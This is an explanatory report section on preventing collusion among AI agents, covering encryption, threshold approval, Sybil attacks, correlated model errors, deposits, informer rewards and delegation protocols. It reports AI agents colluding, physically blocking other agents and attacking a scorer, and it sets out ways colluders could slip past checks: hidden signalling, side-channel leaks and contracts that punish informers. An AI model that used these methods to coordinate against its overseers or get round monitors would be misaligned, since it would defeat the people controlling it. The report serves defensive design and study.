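In Tailor's strictest tests, a program trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing. In broader tests with small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, its success rate was 35 percentage points above guessing on planning and negotiation tasks but only 2 points above on summaries. This fits the theory, since plans leave more choices open than summaries do. In a comparison of simpler defences, a plain check of the message format also reduced the program to guessing, so the tests don't show that the proofs themselves reduce leakage. The argument for using the proofs is that colluding agents may be more capable than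 the test program.

With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per turn. Proving only about one message in six cut the delay on the others to a third of a millisecond, but the verifier has to rely on less computationally intensive checks for those messages.

Tailor also let an adaptive attacker search for better ways to signal. The test program beat guessing by at most 5 percentage points, which was within the limit Tailor had set. But the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.6 bits, and the broker's agent needs only one bit.

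## Key pooling, group approval and duplicate identities

Two agents that can exchange messages freely can also exchange their secret keys, but encryption can stop them from opening a file that neither could open alone. Suppose the company keeps a file on suspected payroll fraud, and only an agent that is both an auditor and a member of the finance team may read it. Auditor has the "auditor" attribute, Accountant has the "finance" attribute, and they have agreed to pool their keys.

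If the company had cut the file's key in half and given one half to all auditors and the other to everyone in finance, Auditor and Accountant could join the halves. Attribute-based encryption prevents this. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, by Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, defines collusion resistance to mean that a group can decrypt a file only if at least one member could have decrypted it alone.

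### Keys that don't combine

A central authority holds a master secret, α, and issues every key. The keys and the encrypted file contain secret numbers only as exponents, in values such as gˢ. Nobody can feasibly work out s from gˢ, but anyone can add and subtract numbers hidden in this way, and an operation called a pairing multiplies two of them. The scheme then works like this:

1. Whoever encrypts the file picks a random number s and masks the contents with αs.
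2. They split s into a share for each required attribute. For "auditor" and "finance", they pick another random number, a, and use the shares s + a and s + 2a. Twice the first share minus the second is s.
3. The authority picks a new random number r for each agent and builds it into every part of that agent's key. The main part contains α + r, and there is a further part for each attribute.
4. An agent with both attributes pairs the main part with the file and gets (α + r)s, which is αs + rs. From its attribute parts it gets r(s + a) and r(s + 2a), and 2r(s + a) − r(s + 2a) = rs. Subtracting rs leaves αs, which unmasks the file.

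Auditor's key contains r₁ and Accountant's contains r₂. If they combine their attribute parts, they get

2r₁(s + a) − r₂(s + 2a) = (2r₁ − r₂)s + 2(r₁ − r₂)a

They need r₁s or r₂s, and this sum gives them neither because r₁ and r₂ differ.

An agent can also derive a key for some of its attributes and pass it on, which applies the attenuation rule to decryption. The derived key contains fresh randomness and is equivalent to one issued by the authority. The result resembles the union bound, but it needs no verifier and holds even if an attacker takes over the server that stores the file.

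The proof assumes that attackers use only the standard operations on these hidden numbers, a limitation that Bethencourt and colleagues acknowledge. The company also has to trust the authority, since anyone with the master secret can open every file.

Collusion resistance doesn't protect a file from a group that includes someone authorized to read it. In the formal security game, the adversary may collect any keys except one that satisfies the file's policy. If Controller has both attributes, it can open the fraud file and send the text to Sender, and no property of the keys prevents this. Under the scheme's date rule, expiry protects only files encrypted after the key expires, so a key that expires in June can't open a file encrypted in July but can still open one encrypted in May.

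### Approval by k of n

The fraud file requires one agent to have both attributes. But for a large payment, the company usually wants separation of duty, so that no single agent can approve it alone. Under threshold approval, a payment needs signatures from at least k of n approvers. The verifier can count separate signatures, or each approver can hold a share of one signing key, with any k shares enough to produce a valid signature. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes such schemes as protection against the theft of a single key.

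Threshold shares are meant to combine, so the protection depends only on the number of colluders. If a payment needs signatures from five of seven approvers, four colluders can't approve one by themselves, but five can approve any payment, and their signatures will be as valid as those of honest approvers.

The seven may also have to agree with one another, for instance because they jointly keep the ledger that limits the company's spending. Byzantine agreement means that the honest members reach the same decision even if up to f others lie, coordinate, or send different messages to different members. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard requirement:

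n ≥ 3f + 1

In a network where messages may be late for a while, a deterministic protocol with n participants can tolerate f arbitrarily faulty ones if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. With n = 7, it can tolerate two.

Suppose a group of seven needs five signatures to approve a decision. Any two sets of five signers overlap in at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. If only two members are colluding, at least one member of the overlap is honest and won't sign two conflicting decisions. With three colluders, the overlap may contain no honest member. The colluders can join two of the honest members to approve spending the last $1,000 on one supplier, and the other two to approve spending it on another, if delays keep each honest pair from learning what the other has signed.

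Requiring more signatures makes conflicting decisions harder but lets fewer members block everything by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required from seven approvers | Colluders who can approve a payment alone | Colluders who can cause conflicting decisions | Colluders who can block every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Five is the only choice that works against two colluders in all three respects. With three colluders, the protocol guarantees neither consistent decisions nor progress.

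The theorem also assumes that honest members carry out the protocol correctly, so the company shouldn't leave that job to language models. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of language models try to agree on a number none of them had a stake in. The groups didn't agree reliably even when every member was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions. Ordinary software can run the agreement protocol and ask each agent only for its vote.

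### One party under many names

These limits apply to identities, but one party may control several. If Bob is dishonest and runs three of the seven approvers under unrelated names, he alone exceeds the limit of two. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

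In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages. A signature shows that two messages came from the same key, but one party can generate as many keys as it likes. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two demanding computational puzzles at once. Douceur proves that such tests have serious gaps:

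- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten identities.
- If the tests happen at different times, one party can pass as any number of identities, because it can use the same computer for each test.
- If a newcomer needs only q existing members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can admit any number of fakes.
- If honest members don't coordinate their tests, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities by having a different group of q honest members vouch for each. With 100 honest members and q = 5, it can gain 20.

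The differences in resources are likely to be extreme among AI agents, since one owner may have a laptop and another a data centre.

Duplicate identities weaken rules that count or rate agents, such as threshold approval, Byzantine agreement and reputation scores. They don't weaken the union bound or attribute-based encryption, because new names bring no new permissions or attributes.

Some owners already run many agents. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of roughly 90 agents each. A vote among those agents would be weak evidence of how many people supported the result, even though running many agents isn't an attack in itself.

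Giving newcomers little influence offers only limited protection against duplicate identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proves that in its reputation system, the influence gained from extra identities grows at most in proportion to their number, with each identity starting at a low weight. But it also acknowledges that an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. If a newcomer's vote counts for 1% of an established member's, 1,000 newcomers have the same weight as ten established members.

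*AgentValve* (2026), a payment system for open agent markets, instead limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to an unfamiliar group. If honest agents will together risk at most $500 on that group, adding fake members to it doesn't raise that limit. This limits the loss even if nobody knows how many real parties there are.

### What an identity registry would have to guarantee

Where the company does need to count approvers, it needs a registry that links each agent to its owner. An owner may have good reasons to run many agents, so the registry can allow that as long as the verifier counts owners instead of agents. The registry must also ensure that no owner can register under two names.

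It is hard to guarantee that each identity belongs to a different entity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing so, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. Biometric checks can establish that a human is unique, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that they don't work for agents, which anyone can copy almost for free. It suggests operator statements, model fingerprints or monetary deposits as possible substitutes, and concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. A deposit makes extra identities more expensive, but a rich attacker can still pay for several.

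ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries, shows how far existing systems are from this. Its contracts, which have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, let agents register identities and rate one another. *AgentValve* cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that few ratings came with declared evidence that the agents had dealt with each other. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

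The registry must also keep an owner's record when the owner deletes an agent and registers a new one. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) does this by attaching violations to the owner. It also requires the record of each interaction to be signed with two different keys. A forger could generate both keys, although the paper claims that a forger would have to steal one. The system must therefore rely mainly on its other checks, which look for suspicious clusters of endorsements, and their thresholds have not yet been tested against a real attack.

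Entries can become out of date in other ways. Someone may steal an agent's identity, so the registry's operator has to detect the theft and revoke the identity. An owner may also replace the model behind a registered agent, a threat listed in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). Even a perfect registry shows only who owns an approver, not whether an attacker has hijacked that approver or paid its owner for a vote.

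### Whether copies count as separate approvers

If one operator runs all seven approvers, the company should count them as one, because the operator can tell all of them what to approve. Copies of one model run by seven different operators are harder to classify, because no single operator controls them all but they can still make the same mistake.

Classical Byzantine fault tolerance lets the f faulty members coordinate as closely as they like, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) isn't quite right to say that it assumes members fail independently. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) locate the difficulty in the remaining members, whom the theory assumes to judge correctly. An approver can follow the protocol and still endorse a bad payment. If f approvers collude and e honest ones mistakenly endorse such a payment, it goes through when f + e reaches the required number of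 signatures. With two colluders and a threshold of five, three mistaken approvers are enough.

Recent studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

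Other researchers express the overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops.

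| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.7 independent votes.

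Choosing models from different developers only partly reduces the overlap in their errors. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a much smaller gap, 0.44 against 0.39. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors in studies by Kim and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues.

Voting can still help, as the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, so the company can't substitute 2.2 for n in the Byzantine formula. It needs to know how often five approvers will accept the same bad payment.

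Suppose each of the seven approvers wrongly accepts one forged invoice in ten. About one forgery in 5,700 will get five signatures if their errors are independent, and one in ten will if they always agree. An intermediate case is that all seven share a single judgement 39% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives the same correlation as in Kohli's panel. About one forgery in 26 then gets through, over 200 times as many as with independent approvers. Another pattern of errors with the same correlation could give a different figure, so the company has to test its own approvers on forged invoices.

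It should also limit how many approvers a single failure can affect. If five of seven approvers must sign, the group can withstand the failure of any one model only if no model runs more than two approvers, which takes at least four models. This doesn't protect against an additional colluder on another model, or against mistakes that the models share. He and Yu argue that more approvers improve safety only if they measurably reduce shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. For invoices, a more useful addition may be ordinary software that compares the bank details with those on file, since a persuasive forgery has no effect on it.

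## Making collusion unprofitable

If five of seven approvers agree to pass a forged invoice, the signature rule can't stop them. But the company can set payments and penalties so that they do better by following the rules than by colluding. Economists call this mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report, such as bids or votes, into a decision and a set of payments.

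The approach works only if agents respond to money, or to a substitute such as a score or access to future work. It is unclear what penalty would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they attacked it mainly to learn how a scorer worked.

### How much a coalition can gain

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of markets where AI agents hire and pay one another, define collusion resistance with two numbers. A mechanism is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if, for every coalition C of at most τ participants and every joint strategy σ_C they might use,

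E[Σ uᵢ(h(σ_C, σ\*₋C))] − E[Σ uᵢ(h(σ\*))] ≤ B

Both sums run over the members of C. The rule h produces the outcome, uᵢ is what the outcome is worth to member i, and σ\* is the behaviour the designer intended. The first term is the total the members can expect if they deviate together while everyone else follows the rules. The second is the total they can expect if nobody deviates. The difference is their gain from colluding, which must not exceed B.

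The definition adds up the members' gains because colluders can compensate one another. A member may lose from the plan as long as the others can cover its loss and still profit. The definition doesn't count the victim's loss, so colluders who gain $10 might cost the company $10,000.

Suppose the company holds an auction between two agents for an hour of server time. The hour is worth $100 to Planner and $80 to Tester. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. An agent acting alone does best by bidding its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. But if Planner pays Tester $30 to bid nothing, both gain.

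| | Planner's gain | Tester's gain | Pair's total | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | $20 | $0 | $20 | $80 |
| Tester bids $0 for a $30 side payment | $70 | $30 | $100 | $0 |

The auction is (1, 0)-collusion-resistant, since no single agent gains by deviating. For coalitions of two, B must be at least $80. If either agent might value the hour at up to $100, B must be $100, because two agents that each valued it at $100 would gain nothing by bidding honestly and $100 by colluding.

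A minimum price reduces this gain. With a minimum of $60, the bribe lowers Planner's price only from $80 to $60, so the pair gains $20. However, the company loses the use of the hour whenever neither agent values it at $60 or more.

Sun and colleagues found that the classical mechanisms they reviewed reach only τ = 1 and B = 0. Some of these auctions prevent a single participant from gaining by bidding under several names, if bidders' valuations are restricted. An owner who enters ten copies of an agent then gains nothing, but two owners who conspire still might. Signatures and shared approval restrict who can authorise a deal, but they don't limit what a group gains from it.

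### Bribes and fixed prices

In *Manipulation through Bribes*, Schummer (2000) studied rules under which no agent can profitably pay another to misreport its preferences. He assumed that a bribe transfers money without loss, so a dollar is worth the same to whoever holds it. If there are finitely many outcomes and the possible preferences form a connected set, with no gaps, no agent's payoff under such a rule can depend on another agent's report.

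To see why this holds for Planner and Tester, suppose Tester's value for the hour can be anything from $0 to $100, and honest reporting is best for each agent acting alone. Let x(v) be Tester's chance of getting the hour when it reports v.

1. If Tester's true value is v and it reports v′, it loses at most (v − v′)(x(v) − x(v′)). If it lost more, an agent whose true value was v′ would do better by reporting v, so honesty would not be best.
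2. Tester's switch from v to v′ can't raise Planner's payoff by more than Tester loses. Otherwise Planner could cover the loss and keep the rest.
3. Now move Tester's report from $0 to $100 in n equal steps. Each step is $100/n, and x rises by at most 1 over all of them together, so the losses add up to at most $100/n.
4. With a million steps, that is a hundredth of a cent. The number of steps has no limit, so Planner's payoff can't rise at all. Taking the steps in reverse shows that it can't fall either.

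Planner's price therefore can't depend on Tester's bid, as it does in the second-price auction. Goldberg and Hartline (2005), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, proved a general version for agents whose private information is a single number, such as what the hour is worth to them. If no coalition of two or more can ever raise its combined utility, the mechanism must essentially offer each agent a take-it-or-leave-it price that the designer fixed in advance. They also showed that if this guarantee only has to hold with high probability, some auctions can come close to the best possible profit or efficiency.

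A fixed price alone doesn't prevent collusion when two agents want the same hour. Suppose the company offers it to Tester for $60 and turns to Planner only if Tester declines. Without collusion, Tester buys the hour and gains $20. But Planner can pay Tester $30 to decline, buy the hour for $60 and still gain $10, which raises the pair's total gain from $20 to $40. To prevent this, the company must choose one agent in advance and leave the hour unused if that agent declines. Even then, Tester might buy the hour and run Planner's job on it. The theorem doesn't cover such proxying because it assumes that a buyer's value comes from its own use.

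The agent that runs the auction may also be part of the coalition. Chung and Shi (2023), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, studied this problem on blockchains, where users bid for space in the next block and a miner assembles it. They looked for a mechanism in which honest bidding is best for each user and no miner can gain from a side deal with even one user. They proved that if block space is limited, the only mechanism that meets both conditions, even with randomisation, is one that never confirms any transaction.

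If there is space for everyone, a fixed fee that nobody receives would make collusion unprofitable, because a miner that doesn't collect the fee can't offer a discount on it. The orchestrator is in the miner's position if it allocates scarce server time among the company's agents.

All three results require the gain from collusion to be zero for every combination of values the agents might have. A company that can tolerate a small gain has more options, such as the auction with a minimum price.

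### Colluders with secrets from one another

In the auction, Planner and Tester each knew what the hour was worth to the other. Without that knowledge, their deal would be harder to arrange, because an agent that values the hour at $5 could claim to value it at $80 and collect $30 for staying out of an auction it would have lost. The colluders, like the company, would then need a way to get agents to report their values truthfully.

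Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, showed that a designer can use colluders' lack of information about each other to make collusion unprofitable. In their model, a regulator deals with two firms that each know only their own costs. The firms can sign a binding side contract, but it has to give each of them a reason to report its costs honestly. If the firms' costs are statistically independent, the regulator can choose its payments so that the side contract gains them nothing, and the regulator does as well as if they couldn't collude.

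This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which let the colluders know each other's values. The result also weakens when the colluders' private information is correlated, as Laffont and Martimort found in a later paper on public goods. Without collusion, a regulator can use one party's report to check another's, but colluders can agree on matching reports.

AI agents may have few secrets from one another. Two agents can exchange their full instructions and logs, although each would need a way to prove its logs were genuine. If they have the same owner, the owner already knows what the hour is worth to each of them. Copies of one model that work from the same documents are likely to have closely correlated information, even if they never communicate.

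### Deposits for approvers

The company can also ask its approvers for a deposit and confiscate it if they approve a bad payment. Sun and colleagues calculate how large it must be. Suppose a payment needs t approvals, each approver has deposited b, and each false approval has a probability of at least q of costing its approver the deposit. A coalition with g to gain from the payment will find it unprofitable to buy the votes if

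b > g / (tq)

Suppose a forged invoice for $10,000 needs five approvals, and each approver has a one-in-four chance of losing their deposit. To make the fraud unprofitable on average, each approver must deposit more than $8,000, because at exactly $8,000 the total expected penalty is 5 × 0.25 × $8,000 = $10,000, the same as the invoice.

Without a deposit, a dishonest approver risks only the loss of future work. For a newly registered agent, that work may be worth almost nothing, however large the payment it is approving.

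The calculation counts deposits, not parties. If one owner runs all five approvers, it has to put up all five deposits and stands to lose all five, so the company doesn't need to know that the approvers belong together. This makes deposits unusually robust against copies. But several other conditions have to hold:

- The confiscated money must leave the coalition. If it goes to another colluder, the members can share it out again.
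- Each job needs its own deposit. An approver that backs ten invoices at once with the same $8,000 can lose it only once.
- Somebody must be able to prove that an approval was false. For a forged invoice, the supplier's records may settle the matter. For a judgement on whether a report is good enough, q may be zero, and then no deposit is large enough.

Honest approvers also bear a cost. One with a 1% chance of losing its $8,000 by mistake on each job needs about $80 per job to cover that risk. Sun and colleagues warn that penalizing only false approvals encourages approvers to refuse good work, since refusing carries no penalty.

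Larger deposits also don't make approvers harder to deceive. A forger whose invoice fools all seven doesn't have to buy any votes. Sun and colleagues prove that, whatever the size of the deposits, the cheapest attack never costs more than the cheapest way to induce the error.

### Letting cartels go bankrupt

Some agent systems punish unhelpful agents without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward its step earns. Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any agent whose wealth falls below zero. An agent that keeps bidding more than its steps bring in therefore goes bankrupt.

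Collusion is profitable when the group as a whole gains money, even if some members lose it. Suppose one agent earns $10 a round from outside the group, while its two partners lose $6 and $3. The partners would soon go bankrupt on their own, but the group gains $1 a round, so the first agent can cover their losses. They don't need a separate payment system, because an agent can transfer money to a partner by bidding too much immediately after the partner has acted.

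Qi and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy eliminates colluders only if every group that could survive loses money overall. Otherwise a cartel may persist or even become a monopoly. This conclusion is theoretical, and their experiments don't test how the population copes with cartels. They measure how well it solves problems, on tasks from mathematics to chip design.

Bankruptcy is therefore a weak defence against deliberate collusion. It removes unprofitable cartels, but agents that respond to incentives would have little reason to form them anyway.

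### Lessons from human cartels

Governments have long tried to make price-fixing and bid-rigging unprofitable. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort governments' methods into five groups and look for counterparts that would work on AI agents.

| Measure | Example among people | Counterpart for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
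| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | The developer can relaunch a slightly altered agent |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | One truck maker, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report, rewards for informers | False reports, and evidence that is hard to check |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening of bids for public contracts | Message logs, overseer agents, random audits | Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating |
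| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Hidden moves, delayed feedback, changing partners | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate oversight, staged deployment, a human shutdown switch | Too many interactions for people to review |

Sanctions can reduce collusion among simple learning programs. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

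But a fine or a ban on an agent works only if the agent has a lasting identity. A developer could change 1% of a banned agent's parameters and release it under a new name, and nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a different one. The company can avoid this question by penalising the agent's owner instead.

Sealed bids help because they let a colluder cheat its partners before they notice. In the second-price auction, Tester had no reason to break its promise, because to win it would have had to outbid Planner's $100 and pay $100 for an hour worth $80 to it. If the winner instead pays its own bid, Planner would bid perhaps $1, expecting no competition, and Tester could secretly bid $2 and gain $78 instead of the promised $30. The deal then depends on trust, unless the agents can make binding promises, for example through a program that holds Tester's money and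 releases it only if Planner wins.

Leniency also turns colluders against one another. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing agents that keep prices high by threatening to punish any agent that cuts its price. The platform promises to reimburse the first agent to cut its price for lost revenue, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliation then no longer deters price cuts, so each agent has an incentive to cut first. In theory, prices fall to the competitive level without the platform paying anything.

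However, an agent can't report collusion it doesn't recognise. A pricing program that has learned to charge more when its rival does may have nothing inside it that corresponds to an agreement. Banerjee's rule avoids this problem because it rewards price cuts rather than reports of collusion.

### Paying agents to inform

The most developed scheme of this kind for agents comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, who designed it for robots that share a workplace. Every agent pays a deposit, D, when it joins. If one of n colluders reports the plan, it receives the deposits of the other n − 1. Reporting pays better than colluding if

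D ≥ (a colluder's total profit) / (n − 1)

In the worst case for this formula, two colluders take all the available work. Liu and colleagues therefore set the deposit at half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit per task. Their final formula leaves out the effort that colluders save by skipping work, so the deposit should be somewhat higher.

An informer must report the collusion before it does any damage, and must lock up a second deposit of the same size as the first. The system's manager then watches whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted. If they don't, the informer forfeits the second deposit. This makes lying risky, but the risk depends on how often the manager believes false reports. With deposits of 1,000, an agent that falsely accuses four others stands to gain 4,000 or lose 1,000, so lying pays on average if the manager believes more than one false report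 in five.

The time limit prevents an agent from profiting first and informing afterwards. But it also removes any financial reason to come forward once the damage has started. MAN, by contrast, received its immunity for exposing a cartel that had been running for years.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 and earned 100 for each task. At the least random setting, every model colluded without a deposit. Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for all three models.

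These deposits are far below what the theory requires. An honest agent earned about 7,000 from roughly 70 tasks, or 100 per task, and the simulation issued 1,000 tasks, so the formula requires a deposit of 50,000. The models stopped colluding at much smaller deposits, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the theorem. They may have been responding to the warning in the rules as much as to the sums involved.

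Rewards mattered as well as penalties. Without rewards for informers, DeepSeek's collusion rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

In separate runs, two agents physically blocked the others, which cut the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to 62.3%. A valid report restored it to 70.5%. Because these runs included an informer by design, they show that a report can reverse the loss but not whether an agent would choose to file one.

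The researchers also gave the models control of two robot arms and a small car. One arm offered the car a share of its earnings to block the other arm, and the car invited the two arms to bid against each other for its help. Under the scheme, the models said they would not collude, and several offered to report collusion. This was more a demonstration than a measurement, and a model's promise not to collude is weaker evidence than its behavior over many runs.

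### Who can defeat the informer's reward

Informers need protection from their former partners, so Liu and colleagues have them sign reports with a ring signature, which proves that the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member it is. In a group of ten agents, someone who has only the signature to go on has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the signer. In the simulation, with a deposit of 1,000, removing this protection raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%.

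But colluders can identify the others in the plan. If there were only two, the one that lost its deposit can tell that the other reported it. With three, each of the two that didn't report has a one-in-two chance of guessing which agent did.

Colluders that can make binding promises can deter informing without being able to identify the informer. Suppose three agents have each deposited 1,000 with the company, so that an informer would receive 2,000. Before they start, each puts 3,000 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically. The contract destroys all the money in it if the company confiscates any member's deposit. An informer would then gain 2,000 and lose 3,000, even if the signature hid its identity perfectly. Liu and colleagues consider loyalty deposits that only a traitor forfeits. Anonymity is a reasonable defence against those, but not against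 a contract that makes every member lose its money. Liu and colleagues' scheme pays its rewards through smart contracts, so its agents could write such a contract.

The reward also depends on the colluders being separate parties, an assumption Liu and colleagues state. If one owner runs all three agents, a report only moves 2,000 from two of the owner's accounts to the third, so the owner has no reason to give up the profits of colluding. But such a group can't make money by reporting itself, because the reward comes out of its own deposits. If the company paid informers from its own funds instead, agents could take turns colluding and confessing, a danger Idowu and colleagues point out.

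The deposit may not deter a hijacked agent at all, since the attacker doesn't pay it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may be less effective against agents that don't act rationally. When an agent has been hijacked, or when all the agents in a group have the same owner, the company can't count on any of them to report the collusion, so it has to find the evidence itself.

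## What current agent delegation protocols promise about colluders

A company that can't count on informers depends more on what its delegation protocol guarantees. The protocols published in 2026 are designed mainly to limit what a compromised agent can do with its permissions. Most barely cover several agents working together, and the one that lists colluders among its adversaries seems inconsistent about them.

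### SentinelAgent's two answers

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a protocol for US government agencies whose agents hand work to each other and to contractors. A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, issues every token and checks every tool call. Patil defines seven properties that the service enforces and says that four of them protect against colluding agents.

| Property | What the service enforces | Credited against colluders |
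|---|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | A child token allows nothing that its parent doesn't | No |
| Intent preservation | The sub-task doesn't appear to conflict with the user's original goal | No |
| Policy preservation | Compliance rules on the first token stay on all later ones | No |
| Forensic reconstruction | An investigator can recover the chain of tokens behind any action | Yes |
| Cascade containment | After someone detects a violation, agents can do only a limited amount before revocation stops them | Yes |
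| Scope-action conformance | An agent can call only the operations listed in its token | Yes |
| Output conformance | An agent can return only the listed types of output | Yes |

Patil describes this as complete coverage of seven kinds of adversary, including two or more agents that coordinate through a side channel. But the paper's closing discussion lists collusion through side channels among the problems that "remain unaddressed".

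Both statements can be true because the four properties still hold when agents collude, but none of them prevents collusion. For example, Reader could pass a customer's details to Sender through a channel that the service doesn't monitor, and Sender could then email them to an outsider.

- Scope-action conformance holds, because the lookup is on Reader's list of operations and the email is on Sender's.
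- Output conformance holds if each output has a permitted type, such as "customer reply". The service checks the type and not the meaning of the text, a limitation that Patil acknowledges.
- Forensic reconstruction gives the investigator two correct chains, one from the lookup back through Reader and one from the email back through Sender. Neither includes the message between them, because no token changed hands.
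- Cascade containment starts when someone detects a violation, and here neither agent has violated anything the service checks. If an investigator later revoked Reader's token, the service would also revoke every token derived from it. Sender's token came from the orchestrator, so it would stay valid.

These properties limit the damage. The colluders can't call an unlisted operation, and the investigator can find out who made each call. But "complete coverage" is a misleading name for this, since most people would take it to mean the attack fails.

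Patil credits authority narrowing with limiting a single compromised agent but not colluders, although by the union bound it limits colluders too.

Patil's theorems don't rule out the leak either. The protocol assumes that at least one agent in every chain is honest. In the example, the orchestrator is honest and belongs to both chains, but it doesn't see the side channel. Another theorem shows that if two chains running at the same time each satisfy all seven properties, the two together do as well, provided the service rechecks a chain whenever the other changes data that the first one uses. The proof relies on each property concerning only a chain's own tokens, so the theorem doesn't limit what the two chains achieve together.

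Patil also considers attackers who evade some but not all of the seven properties. In each of the 2⁷ − 2 = 126 possible combinations, at least one property still constrains the attacker, but Reader and Sender don't need to evade any of the properties.

In Patil's benchmark, the system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. Patil notes that the same person designed the attacks and the defence, and built each type of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The seven types include replaying an expired token and calling an operation outside the agent's scope. None involves two agents combining permitted actions, so the perfect score isn't evidence about collusion.

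### Protocols that don't single out colluders

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists six threats that its protocol should counter, from false identities to agents that deny what they did. The list does not include collusion, but the design makes one form of it harder. A protected component, the kernel, holds each agent's private key and signs on the agent's behalf, so Reader has no key to give to Sender. Reader can still ask the kernel to sign a lookup that Sender wants.

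InterSAGE also has an unusual rule for cooperation. When agents A and B open a session together, the session's permissions are

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)

where S_A and S_B are the most that each agent may ever do, and S_policy is what B's own access policy allows A. The session gets the intersection of their permissions, whereas colluders can use the union. Sender may not pay anyone, so a session between Sender and Payer can't include payments. This protects an honest Payer from being tricked into paying on Sender's behalf. A dishonest Payer can close the session and make the payment under its own identity.

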